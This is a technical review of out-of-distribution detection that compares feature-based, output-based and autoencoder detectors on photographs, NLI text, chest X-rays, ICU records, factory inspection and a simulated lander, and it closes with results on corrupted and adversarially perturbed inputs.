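A low AUROC may mean that the features lack the information needed to separate ID from OOD images, or that the detector uses the features badly. To tell which, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images and tested it on held-out images. Because this classifier was trained on OOD images, which real detectors don't have access to, they treated its AUROC as an estimate of the best any score on those features could achieve. If the classifier reached 93%, for example, they would count the remaining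 7 points as irreducible error.

The experiments used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The OOD images were textures, iNaturalist's plants and animals, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's *ImageNet-OOD*, a set of ImageNet-21K images whose classes don't overlap with the thousand that the networks learned. On the harder sets, even the linear classifier could not clearly separate in-distribution images from OOD ones.

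However, a linear classifier does not set a true upper limit on detection performance. Suppose that on a single feature, two ID classes cluster tightly at −3 and 3, and the OOD inputs cluster at 0. A linear classifier can only rank inputs by increasing or decreasing feature value, so its AUROC is 50%. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the nearest class mean, so it separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly.

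With hundreds of features, a linear classifier has many more ways to separate two groups than with only a few. In a test of twelve networks on ImageNet-OOD, it always beat the best of six standard detectors, so it is a useful benchmark for them. But "irreducible" is too strong a word for its errors, because a nonlinear classifier trained on the same features might do better, and earlier layers might contain information the last one has lost.

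The test can also make features look more informative about new classes than they are. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) trained linear classifiers to separate ID from OOD images using features from four networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer fine-tuned separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their AUROC was at least about 94% on all 24 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. It was close to 100% for CIFAR-10 against STL-10, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. The linear classifier must therefore have relied mostly on other differences, perhaps in how the photographs were taken or resized. This is less of a problem with ImageNet-OOD because its images come from the same larger collection as the ID images.

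A detector can also appear to fail because a benchmark labels familiar inputs as OOD. Balachandran tested a classifier of scanned documents on memos, which were labeled OOD in one test set even though the classifier had trained on them. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 55.5%, which rose to 93.7% after the classifier was retrained without memos.

### The right directions for the wrong outliers

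Balachandran's hardest pair of image datasets was CIFAR-100 for training and CIFAR-10 for testing. On the same ResNet-50 features, the linear classifier reached 95.3%, while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors reached 63.5%. Most of the detectors' error here came from lacking information about which differences distinguish the new inputs.

Suppose ID features vary independently in 512 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and OOD features vary in the same way, but with their mean shifted by 4 in one direction. The table shows how the approximate AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on which directions it includes.

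| Directions used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the shifted one | 99.5% |
| 32, including the shifted one | 88% |
| All 512 | 64% |
| 32, without the shifted one | 50% |

The shift is the same size in the first three rows, but each extra direction adds random variation to the distance. Removing directions reduces that variation, but it helps only if the useful direction is kept.

To test this on real features, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the ID and OOD features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis detector its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier.

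With the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions that worked for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist images significantly worse. This is consistent with the results of Ren and colleagues, who found the useful information in one kind of direction, and of Kamoi and Kobayashi, who found it in the opposite kind on different dataset pairs.

Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to find the useful directions from ID data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, they improved on the plain Mahalanobis distance for the ResNets, but for the vision transformers they barely helped or did worse. Neither matched the Mahalanobis detector whose directions were chosen using the OOD images.

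Balachandran gives a mathematical reason for the difficulty. If ID and OOD features are Gaussian with the same covariance, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector fitted to the ID features depends only on the distance between the two means relative to the spread of the ID features. The direction of the shift makes no difference, because the detector has no information about it. A classifier trained on both sets of features can use that direction and ignore the others.

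Detection can still work despite this when the shift is large. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, Balachandran found a gap of only 0.1 points between a linear classifier and the best detector. The gap was 2 to 10 points on most near-OOD tests with text and documents, and 29 points on one set of newsgroup posts. These gaps are approximate because the linear classifier used measurements of how the network reacts to disruption, while the standard detectors used its ordinary features. Balachandran also withdrew an earlier claim that the gap grows steadily as OOD data get closer. The correlation had come from measuring closeness with a detector and disappeared under an independent measure.

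### Unsure about the label

Where the features of ID and OOD images overlap, detectors that use the classifier's outputs also fail to separate them, because the logits are computed from those features. These detectors can also confuse uncertainty about which known class an image belongs to with uncertainty about whether it belongs to any. The classifier may give similar probabilities to several classes for an image that is plainly ID, or a high probability to one class for an image that belongs to none of them.

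Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about these photographs than about other in-distribution images. In their tests, output-based detectors had an AUROC of about 60% when separating only these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images.

ImageNet classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ID images, and detection was close to chance. In a smaller experiment, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same high confidence as it had for real trucks. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, a top-probability threshold set to accept 95% of ID images also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images.

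Whether a detector should rely on doubt about the label depends on its purpose. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky distinguish detecting new classes from detecting inputs on which the classifier is likely to fail. For the second purpose, they found that complex detectors did about as well as the classifier's top probability, or worse. Flagging a photograph with two possible labels is a false alarm if the goal is to find new classes, but it may help an operator catch the classifier's mistakes.

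Li and colleagues found similar errors in text. They tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right 96.3% of the time. The OOD data were SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia articles. A detector that guesses would have an FPR of 95%. The paper reports FPRs above 95% on SNLI and above 92% on QNLI for the output-based detectors, although its table gives 83% to 88% for QNLI.

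The SNLI result is weak evidence about how BART would handle a new kind of meaning. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART can be both confident and correct on it. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) separates changes in background, such as the style of a text, from changes in meaning. Across its 14 pairs of English datasets, classifier confidence and density models behaved differently on the two kinds of change. SNLI differs from Multi-NLI mainly in background. QNLI is a better test because it is a different task.

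### Larger models

Networks trained on more varied images should learn more features and therefore miss fewer new classes. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks on ImageNet-OOD, from a ResNet-18 to the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on 142 million images. The linear classifier improved slowly with scale, and its AUROC was still below 95% on the largest model. The best of the six standard detectors scored well below it, and choosing directions with knowledge of the OOD set again recovered much of the difference.

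The practical gain was larger than this suggests. With a ResNet-50, detectors that used the top probability accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images, and those that used the largest logit accepted 80.4%. With the largest DINOv2 model, these rates fell to 56.2% and 44.8%. Scale therefore improved the largest-logit detector a great deal, but it still accepted nearly half of the new images.

Pretraining can also inflate results by exposing a network to the classes later tested as new. ImageNet-OOD is made of ImageNet-21K images, and among 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did far better on it than others with similar accuracy. The same caution applies to Fort and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

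Combining features and logits did not solve the problem either. Two such combinations, ViM and the sum of the Mahalanobis score and the top probability, helped some networks detect textures but had no consistent advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a dog has the same features as a cat, it also has the same logits, so adding the two scores cannot separate them.

Another approach estimates uncertainty by measuring how much a prediction would change under other models that fit the training data equally well. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, because fewer models still fit, but more images of the training classes don't make an unseen class any more familiar. Li and colleagues trained such a method to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. Its ability to detect OOD images got worse with more training data, until it was about as good as a single ordinary model.

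### What a density leaves out

A density model might seem to avoid these problems, because it learns how likely each input is under the ID data and does not need classes. Li and colleagues object that this is only half of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are

p(OOD | x) / p(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] · [p(OOD) / p(ID)]

The last factor is the same for every input, so the ranking depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID). A density model estimates only the denominator. Ranking inputs by the denominator alone is correct if OOD inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs, but real OOD inputs are not.

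In their example, the input is a single number. ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the ID data rates −3 as more abnormal than 1.5, because −3 is further from 0. But −3 is about 3,000 times more likely under the ID curve than under the OOD curve, while 1.5 is 2.7 times more likely under the OOD curve. The perfect density model has an AUROC of 85.5%. A model centred far below 0 fits the ID data very badly but has an AUROC of 92.1%, because it ranks smaller numbers as more normal, which is the best possible order here.

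Li and colleagues found something similar with real features. They fitted the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussians to ImageNet features from a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. As they did, the Gaussians fitted the ID data less well, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily rose. The effect depends on the outliers, since Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the fitted covariance worked better when CIFAR-10 was the ID data and house numbers were the outliers.

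The level of detail a model learns also affects which inputs it rates as unlikely. Suppose the ID data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, with the cats split evenly among 10 breeds and the dogs among 1,000. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, although both are equally normal to someone who wants to detect other animals. Large generative models can also fail as autoencoders do, by accurately reconstructing unfamiliar inputs. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did this with noisy pictures of textures it had never trained on, so its reconstruction error was useless for detecting them, though it did reasonably well on iNaturalist.

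Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the full ratio is the principled score, although other researchers often present ratio methods as a patch for density models. This agrees with the criticism from Li and colleagues, but the ratio is difficult to compute in practice because it requires some stand-in for the unknown OOD distribution.

A classifier can learn an extra class for foreign inputs from examples. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the foreign class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure had similar limits with a CIFAR-10 classifier, improving detection on most OOD sets but not on MNIST. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that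 came from other sources or had added corruption, because it had taught the network to be unsure about a wide range of images.

More varied examples might work better, as random internet photographs did in Ruff and colleagues' one-class tests. Training the keyboard and porcupine network with such photographs as its foreign class would test this directly.

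## Does the advantage hold for medical images, tabular records and industrial inspection?

Most of the comparisons so far used photographs. On medical images, classifier-based detectors usually still beat autoencoders, but neither kind reliably detects unfamiliar diseases. On hospital records, an autoencoder does about as well as the Mahalanobis detector and far better than ODIN. Factory inspection usually has no classifier to protect, but deep features still help, even when they come from a classifier trained on other images.

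### Wrong image, bad image, new disease

Cao and colleagues compared both kinds of detector in four medical settings. The classifiers looked for lung and heart conditions in frontal chest X-rays, for the same conditions in side views, for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and for cancer in microscope slides of lymph nodes. The OOD images were of three kinds:

- images unrelated to the task, such as handwritten digits or an X-ray of a hand
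- images of the right body part that someone had taken or prepared wrongly, such as a side view sent to a classifier for frontal views
- correctly taken images of a disease that was missing from the training data

The classifier-based detectors included the top probability, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector, nearest neighbours on the classifier's features, and a small binary classifier trained on those features to separate ID from OOD images. The independent ones were mostly autoencoders of several designs and did not include Deep-SVDD. As in OD-test, every detector was tuned on some OOD datasets and tested on different ones.

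In every setting except the retina photographs, the three best classifier-based detectors were more accurate than all the autoencoders. The binary classifier had the highest average accuracy. It also made the most use of OOD examples, because it trained on them, while the autoencoders needed them only to set a threshold. The Mahalanobis detector, which used OOD examples to choose its settings, also beat the autoencoders on average.

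Two other differences favoured the classifier-based detectors. Their classifier was a DenseNet pretrained on ImageNet, while the main autoencoders were trained from scratch. To save computation, every image given to the autoencoders was also shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes much of the detail in an X-ray. Autoencoders with the same pretraining and higher-resolution images might have narrowed the gap.

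Many detectors were good at identifying unrelated and badly prepared images, except on the lymph node slides. Unseen diseases were much harder to detect. On both kinds of chest X-ray, no detector of either kind did significantly better than guessing across the repeated trials. An X-ray with an unfamiliar nodule is otherwise an ordinary chest X-ray, and the autoencoder's codes for such images were mixed in with those for familiar images.

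Cao and colleagues' ranking was almost the reverse of the one in OD-test, even though they used the same code for the methods both studies tested. They attribute the reversal to the images and tasks, because they had searched widely for good settings for every method.

### A knee and a broken rib

The Mahalanobis detector can be excellent or nearly useless on chest X-rays, depending on what it has to detect. In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, it used the last layer before the output of a classifier for 14 chest conditions. Its AUROC was 97.3% on X-rays of assorted other body parts, 98.5% on arms and shoulders, and 98.8% on children's hands. A detector using the classifier's largest logit reached only 67.5%, 71.6% and 78.6% on the same images.

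According to the study, this happens because the outputs reflect little except the labels. Each logit measures the evidence for one chest condition, so an image of a knee can produce ordinary logits even though its features look nothing like those of a chest. The study did not test an autoencoder, which might also have done well, since Cao and colleagues found that many detectors could reject unrelated images.

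Berger and colleagues tested the detectors on two harder tasks using CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. They trained one classifier to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, and used images of fractures as the OOD data. They trained another to tell cloudy areas in the lung from fluid around it, and used images of fractures or pneumonia as the OOD data. The table gives AUROCs for these two tasks and for a standard test on photographs.

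| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | X-rays: fractures | X-rays: fractures or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 93.9% | 67.8% | 45.8% |
| ODIN | 96.4% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 58.0% | 52.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector was the best of the three on photographs but close to guessing on X-rays. Berger and colleagues first suspected that the X-ray network had too many features, because the layer they used had about 400,000 activations, compared with 41,000 in the CIFAR-10 network. But when they reduced the number by pooling neighbouring activations, the AUROC fell further.

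They then plotted the features in two dimensions. The CIFAR-10 classes formed separate groups, while the two X-ray classes overlapped and the fractures lay among them. Suppose two classes have means at 0 and 4 on a single feature, and an OOD input lands at 2. If each class has a standard deviation of 0.3, the input is 6.7 standard deviations from both means and easy to reject. If the standard deviation is 3, the input is 0.67 standard deviations from both means, about as close as a typical member of either class is to its own mean.

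The classifiers' accuracy fits this explanation. It was 95% on CIFAR-10 but 89% and 76% on the two X-ray tasks, so the X-ray classes were harder to separate. The plots are weaker evidence, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort the distances.

Berger and colleagues' results for ODIN are hard to reconcile with those of Cao and colleagues, who also tested ODIN and found no detector that could reliably recognise unseen diseases. Berger and colleagues used classifiers with only two classes and left out X-rays showing both a familiar and an unfamiliar condition. Either choice could have made the task easier.

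### Pacemakers and the choice of layer

The Mahalanobis detector may also fail because it uses features from the wrong layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, added grey squares or white rings to chest X-rays and measured the distance after every step of a ResNet-18. The squares were easiest to detect in early layers, and the rings at a different depth. Lee and colleagues had addressed the choice of layer by combining layers with weights fitted on outliers, but in this study the weights that suited one shape made the other harder to detect.

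Anthony and Kamnitsas then tested two real differences between scans. They labelled half of CheXpert's frontal scans by hand and trained classifiers, only on scans without medical devices, to recognise fluid around the lungs. In one test, the OOD scans showed pacemakers. In the other, the classifier had trained only on scans of men and the OOD scans were of women. The table gives AUROCs for the ResNet-18.

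| Detector | Pacemakers | Women's scans |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| ODIN | 66.1% | 60.4% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers weighted equally | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers except the last hidden one | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The last hidden layer did worse than the top probability in both tests, and leaving that layer out of the sum added 6 to 7 points. The network only had to detect fluid around the lungs, so encoding a pacemaker in its last layer would have helped little.

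The figures for the best single layer can't be achieved in practice, because the best layer differed between tests and finding it requires the OOD scans. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest dividing the network into four parts, each with its own detector and threshold, and rejecting a scan if any detector flags it. Over the two tests, this gave a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for one weighted sum of the layers. However, they chose the thresholds using the same two kinds of OOD scan, so the gain is an upper bound.

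Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned ODIN on OOD images, but it still scored far lower in their tests than the 84% to 86% it reached in Berger and colleagues' tests, even though both studies used CheXpert. ODIN is therefore not a dependable substitute for the Mahalanobis detector on chest X-rays.

It is debatable whether women's scans should count as OOD for a classifier trained on men's scans. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven changes that can make a medical image OOD, including a new group of patients and a different scanner type, body part or disease. But the classifier may still recognise fluid in women's lungs, in which case rejecting their scans only wastes time.

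### Hospital records

Hospital records are tables of measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used data from patients' first 48 hours in intensive care to train models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They summarised 14 measurements by statistics such as the mean and the maximum over different parts of that period, which gave 588 features per patient.

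The classifier-based scores all measured predictive uncertainty, either from a single network or from the disagreement among several. The detectors that did not use the classifier were an autoencoder and a probabilistic version of PCA, which scores a patient's record by its probability under a simple model of the training data. The experiment did not include the Mahalanobis detector or ODIN, so it tests the classifier's outputs and not its deep features.

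Ulmer and colleagues corrupted the test records by multiplying one feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Larger errors should be easier to detect, and they were for the autoencoder and PCA. But for most of the classifier-based scores, the AUROC fell to well below 50% as the error grew.

For example, suppose the logit for death is 0.5x − 2, where x is one measurement on a standard scale. At x = 1, the probability of death is 18%, so the top probability is 82%. If someone enters 100 by mistake, the logit is 48 and the top probability is almost 100%, so the classifier is more confident about the erroneous record than about the plausible one.

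An autoencoder can also fail on inputs far from its training data, but this tends not to happen when only one feature is multiplied. In the earlier example of points on a diagonal line, multiplying only the second coordinate of (5, 5) by 100 gives (5, 500). The linear autoencoder rebuilds this point as (252.5, 252.5), with a mean squared error of about 61,000.

In the second test, Ulmer and colleagues removed one real group of patients at a time from the training data and treated it as OOD. The groups included newborns, women, Black patients, people with epilepsy or kidney failure, and people admitted for planned treatment. Only newborns were easy to detect. The autoencoder and PCA also did poorly on most of the other groups, but didn't fall as far below chance as some of the classifier-based scores.

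Many of these groups had statistically significant differences from the other patients in more than half of their features. With thousands of patients, however, even a small difference in averages is significant, including when the two groups overlap almost completely. A detector has to judge one patient at a time, so such a difference gives it little help.

Detectors can miss a group of patients for whom a model's predictions are less accurate. Most models trained without emergency patients predicted deaths among them with an AUROC of 71% to 75%, compared with about 85% on ordinary test patients, yet the detectors barely distinguished the two groups. Some of the drop may come from the smaller training set, since emergency patients made up 87% of the records.

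### Does the ranking reverse?

In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) ran the comparison that Ulmer and colleagues had left out, testing 17 detectors that use a trained classifier, including ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, against seven that do not. The data came from two intensive care databases: eICU, which covers many American hospitals, and MIMIC-IV, which is less varied. The classifiers again predicted death in hospital.

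The table gives average AUROCs over five runs. The classifier-based detectors use a ResNet adapted to tabular data. In the first two columns, the OOD patients come from the other database. In the third, the normal patients began their stay in a heart unit and the OOD patients in other units. The last three columns use eICU. In the first of these, white patients are normal and other ethnic groups are OOD. In the other two, one feature is multiplied by 10 or 1,000.

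| Detector | eICU vs MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV vs eICU | Other care units | Other ethnic groups | One feature × 10 | One feature × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 96.5% | 99.8% | 79.4% | 55.1% | 80.5% | 90.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.9% | 99.7% | 74.0% | 58.4% | 74.4% | 91.3% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 91.2% | 93.0% | 57.7% | 59.2% | 69.5% | 87.9% |
| ODIN | 63.7% | 19.6% | 65.0% | 51.3% | 49.4% | 16.8% |
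| Top probability | 63.6% | 19.5% | 65.0% | 51.3% | 49.4% | 16.8% |

The autoencoder beats ODIN in every column, by as much as 80 points, which is the opposite of the usual result on photographs. It is roughly level with the Mahalanobis detector, doing better on moderate errors and on patients from other care units, and slightly worse on patients from other ethnic groups, where no detector does well.

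ODIN barely improves on the classifier's top probability for these records. Its temperature makes no difference with only two classes, and its small change to the input had hardly any effect, although it had helped on Berger and colleagues' X-rays.

The Mahalanobis detector's results also depend on the classifier's architecture. With eICU as the normal data and MIMIC-IV as OOD, its AUROC was 96.9% on the ResNet but about 84% on a plain network and on a transformer. The autoencoder doesn't use the classifier, so it doesn't have this dependence. However, the transformer reduced overconfidence, and with MIMIC-IV as the normal data it raised ODIN's AUROC from 19.6% to 66.3%.

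Deep features may matter less for tabular records because the measurements are already meaningful. A single pixel is almost no help in telling whether a photograph shows a frog, so a detector for photographs needs a network that has learned which patterns matter. A patient's average blood pressure is informative on its own, and an autoencoder can learn how it normally relates to the other measurements. Neither benchmark tests this explanation directly.

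Neither study includes Deep-SVDD. Their results show that an autoencoder can match deep features on hospital records, but they don't show whether Deep-SVDD can.

### A new patient or a new class?

A high AUROC for telling two hospital databases apart is useful only if the detector should reject patients from the other database. Ulmer and colleagues, who used eICU and an earlier version of MIMIC, found that most of their models predicted deaths about equally well in both. A detector that rejected every patient from the other database would have scored perfectly in their test, but most of the predictions it blocked would have been sound.

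*CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) bases its benchmark on this distinction. A detector must accept data from a new person, shop or time period as long as the class is familiar, and reject only unknown classes. The paper tests models such as TabPFN, a pretrained network that reads a table of labelled examples alongside each new row and predicts that row's class without further training.

Ordinary tests hide the difficulty because a random split puts rows from the same person in both the labelled examples and the test set. When Wu and colleagues replaced the normal test rows with rows from new people or other new sources, the AUROC of all eight detectors they tried fell by 5 to 16 points.

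On a table of recorded gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 98% for known classes from known sources, 51% for known classes from new sources and 76% for an unknown class. The unknown class therefore looked more normal than known classes from new sources. The confidence score had an AUROC of 17.7%, while distance to the nearest labelled rows, measured on the table's own columns rather than the network's features, reached 86.7%.

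That distance has the opposite weakness, because it also tends to flag rows from new sources. Wu and colleagues address this by removing some sources from the labelled examples and scoring the rows from those sources as if they were new. These scores show how far rows from an acceptable new source usually lie from the rest. The detector compares three distances and the model's confidence with these scores, then combines the results, giving less weight to distances that react strongly to new sources.

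The combined detector was the best of 17 detectors on 14 tables. Its AUROC was 7.4 points higher than that of a nearest-neighbour detector tuned to tolerate new sources. The combined detector uses three distances: a Mahalanobis distance on the network's features, one that uses the class labels, and one that needs only the table's columns. It therefore draws on both classifier-based and classifier-free methods.

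### Scratches, dents and missing parts

In industrial inspection, the task is to find defects, and the normal data usually show one product in good condition. There are no classes to tell apart, so there is no classifier whose features a detector could use. Medicine has a similar task, in which a model trained on healthy scans is used to detect disease. Hong and colleagues exclude this medical task from their survey because it is a separate task rather than a check on another model.

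A detector can still use features from a classifier trained for a different task. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) used EfficientNet-B4, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They tested it on MVTec AD, which contains photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, including pills and screws. For each kind, they fitted a Gaussian to the features of the normal images at each of nine depths of the network, then scored each test image by the sum of its Mahalanobis distances from the nine Gaussians.

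The table compares average AUROCs. Rippel and colleagues took the nearest-neighbour figure from earlier work and ran the other detectors themselves.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder, average error | 78.8% |
| Autoencoder, with a minimum defect size | 81.8% |
| One-class support vector machine on EfficientNet features | 78.1% |
| Nearest neighbours on Wide ResNet features | 85.5% |
| Mahalanobis on EfficientNet features | 95.2% |
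| Mahalanobis, only directions with little normal variation | 95.8% |
| EfficientNet trained further on examples of the defects | 96.3% |

The Mahalanobis detector beat the autoencoder by at least 13 points, even though the second version of the autoencoder used the size of the smallest defect in the test set. The Mahalanobis detector also came within a point of a network trained on labelled defects, which factories rarely have enough of.

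The one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, used the same EfficientNet features but did no better than the autoencoder, so good features alone were not enough. The choice of layer also mattered. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 60.3% at the first of the nine depths, 96.7% at the seventh and 93.1% at the last.

Rippel and colleagues tested which directions in the features help detect defects. At the seventh depth, removing the directions that together accounted for only 1% of the variation among normal images lowered the AUROC from 96.7% to 93.4%. Keeping only those directions gave an AUROC of 96.1%. A scratch evidently changes features that hardly vary among undamaged products. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found a similar pattern with CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

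This may explain why detectors trained only on normal images do badly. An autoencoder with a short code uses it to encode the differences between normal images, so it tends to leave out properties that never change. Deep-SVDD learns properties that stay constant, but it can't learn from normal images alone which of these would change if the product were damaged. ImageNet is varied enough that a classifier trained on it has already learned many properties that damage would change.

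PatchCore, the inspection method that ran out of time on OpenOOD's other tests, also depends on a classifier trained on other images. It divides each normal photograph into patches, stores a selection of their features, and measures how far a new photograph's patch features are from the stored ones. Comparing patches helps it detect small defects, which averaging over the whole image can hide. PatchCore does not screen inputs for a classifier, but its features still come from training on labelled photographs. The industrial inspection results therefore match those on one-class CIFAR-10, where ImageNet features also did best.

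Setting the threshold was harder than ranking the images. Rippel and colleagues treated the features from the seventh depth as Gaussian and calculated a threshold that should have rejected 0.3% of normal products. It rejected 13.5% of the normal test images with the smallest EfficientNet and 44.7% with EfficientNet-B4, even after they had added altered copies of the training images. Each product had too few normal images to estimate how hundreds of features vary together.

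### A simulated lander

Systems trained by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, can also face conditions they were not trained for. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft whose control network has learned to land it. It introduces nine faults, such as noisy sensors, delayed readings or an engine command that sticks.

The autoencoder had an average AUROC of 70.5% across the faults, compared with 64.9% for the Mahalanobis detector. This result isn't evidence against deep features, because the Mahalanobis detector was applied directly to the recorded flight data, and no detector in the benchmark used the inner layers of the control network.

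The best detector, at 87.4%, predicts the lander's next state from its current state and the engine command, and flags large prediction errors. It has an advantage with faults that leave each individual reading normal, such as a delay, where an ordinary position and speed arrive at the wrong time. It still reached only 69.7% on delays. Running the Mahalanobis detector on the control network's features, with the same flights and faults, would show whether a trained network's features help here as they do with photographs.

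## Does the advantage survive corrupted and adversarial inputs?

The advantage largely disappears under deliberate attack. Song and colleagues slightly altered OOD photographs to get them past the detectors, and every detector of either kind accepted more than 80% of the altered photographs. Training the classifier to resist such changes makes the attack harder, but the detectors built on it then lose most of their lead on unaltered photographs.

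### Blur, noise and other corruptions

Song and colleagues first tested 22 kinds of accidental damage, grouped into geometric, blurring, noise, photometric (such as brightness) and weather effects. They expected damage to make an OOD image easier to reject, because the clean training images contain nothing like it.

Noise tended to lower the false positive rate (FPR). But geometric changes and blurring raised the Mahalanobis detector's FPR about fivefold on VOC12 and ImageNet, from 10.8% to very roughly 54% on VOC12 and from 7.3% to very roughly 37% on ImageNet. The same changes lowered it modestly on MNIST and Internet Photos.

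This pattern fits the suspicion that the detector rejected VOC12 and ImageNet partly because of traces of resizing. Blurring or reshaping an image would smooth away such traces, and Internet Photos may have had none. Song and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The corruption test covered only ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, so it can't show whether a detector that doesn't use the classifier's features would do better. An autoencoder might well be worse at detecting blurred images, since smooth images are easy to reconstruct.

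A dirty lens affects both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) images, so Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, applied 15 corruptions to both. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the AUROC of CSI fell from 92.2% to an average of 68.1%. The AUROC of VOS, which trains a classifier with artificial outliers, fell from 87.9% to 72.5%. Gaussian noise brought both methods close to guessing, probably because it made the ID images look unusual too, but VOS did better with two other kinds of noise. The comparison did not include an autoencoder or Deep-SVDD.

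### Images altered to get through

In the adversarial test, Song and colleagues changed each colour value of an OOD image by at most 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole system and wants the detector to accept the image and the classifier to give it a label of the attacker's choice. The table gives average FPRs at 95% TPR, calculated from their results for the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

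| Detector | All six sets, unaltered | All six sets, altered | Three photo sets, unaltered | Three photo sets, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 21% | 95% | 24% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 17% | 63% | 32% | 94% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 13% | 79% | 21% | 98% |
| Outlier Exposure | 16% | 82% | 26% | 100% |
| Autoencoder | 34% | 45% | 68% | 90% |
| Deep-SVDD | 48% | 93% | 69% | 100% |

The autoencoder has the lowest average FPR on altered images, but only because it still rejected every digit and all the noise. It accepted 90% of photographs, close to the Mahalanobis detector's 94% and the chance level of 95%. Most of the 18-point gap between the two detectors' average FPRs comes from MNIST, where the attack raised the Mahalanobis detector's FPR from 8.9% to 94.1%.

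Deep-SVDD accepted nearly every altered photograph and digit, so a detector gains no protection simply from being separate from the classifier.

The autoencoder resisted the attack somewhat better than these percentages suggest, because it already accepted many photographs before the attack. Of the VOC12 photographs each detector had rejected, the attack got about 73% accepted by the autoencoder, about 95% by the Mahalanobis detector, and almost 100% by Deep-SVDD.

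### Were the attacks equally strong?

The attacks may have differed in strength even though the limit on pixel changes was the same for every detector. Song and colleagues' attacker had to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time, and a change that helps fool one can make the other harder to fool.

Replacing the classifier with one trained to resist attacks lowered the unchanged autoencoder's FPR on altered VOC12 photographs from 88.2% to 55.6%, about the same as without any attack. With the same resistant classifier, ODIN accepted 50% of altered images and 81% of unaltered ones, so an attacker trying only to get past ODIN would have done better with unaltered images. The FPRs under attack are therefore minimum figures for what an attacker could achieve, and they may understate the danger more for some detectors than for others.

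A detector's robustness can depend on what the attack targets. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022), one supposedly resistant detector had an AUROC of 81.3% when the attack targeted the classifier, but 54.4% when it targeted the detector's own score.

Testing a detector only against small pixel changes can also make it look safe. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) introduced ALOE, which trains a classifier on altered ID images and altered outliers. According to Mirzaei and Mathis, the original evaluation let each pixel change by only 1 step. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a limit of 8 steps, with the classifier's top probability as the score. They found that attacking both ID and OOD images cut ALOE's AUROC from 84.3% to 28.7%.

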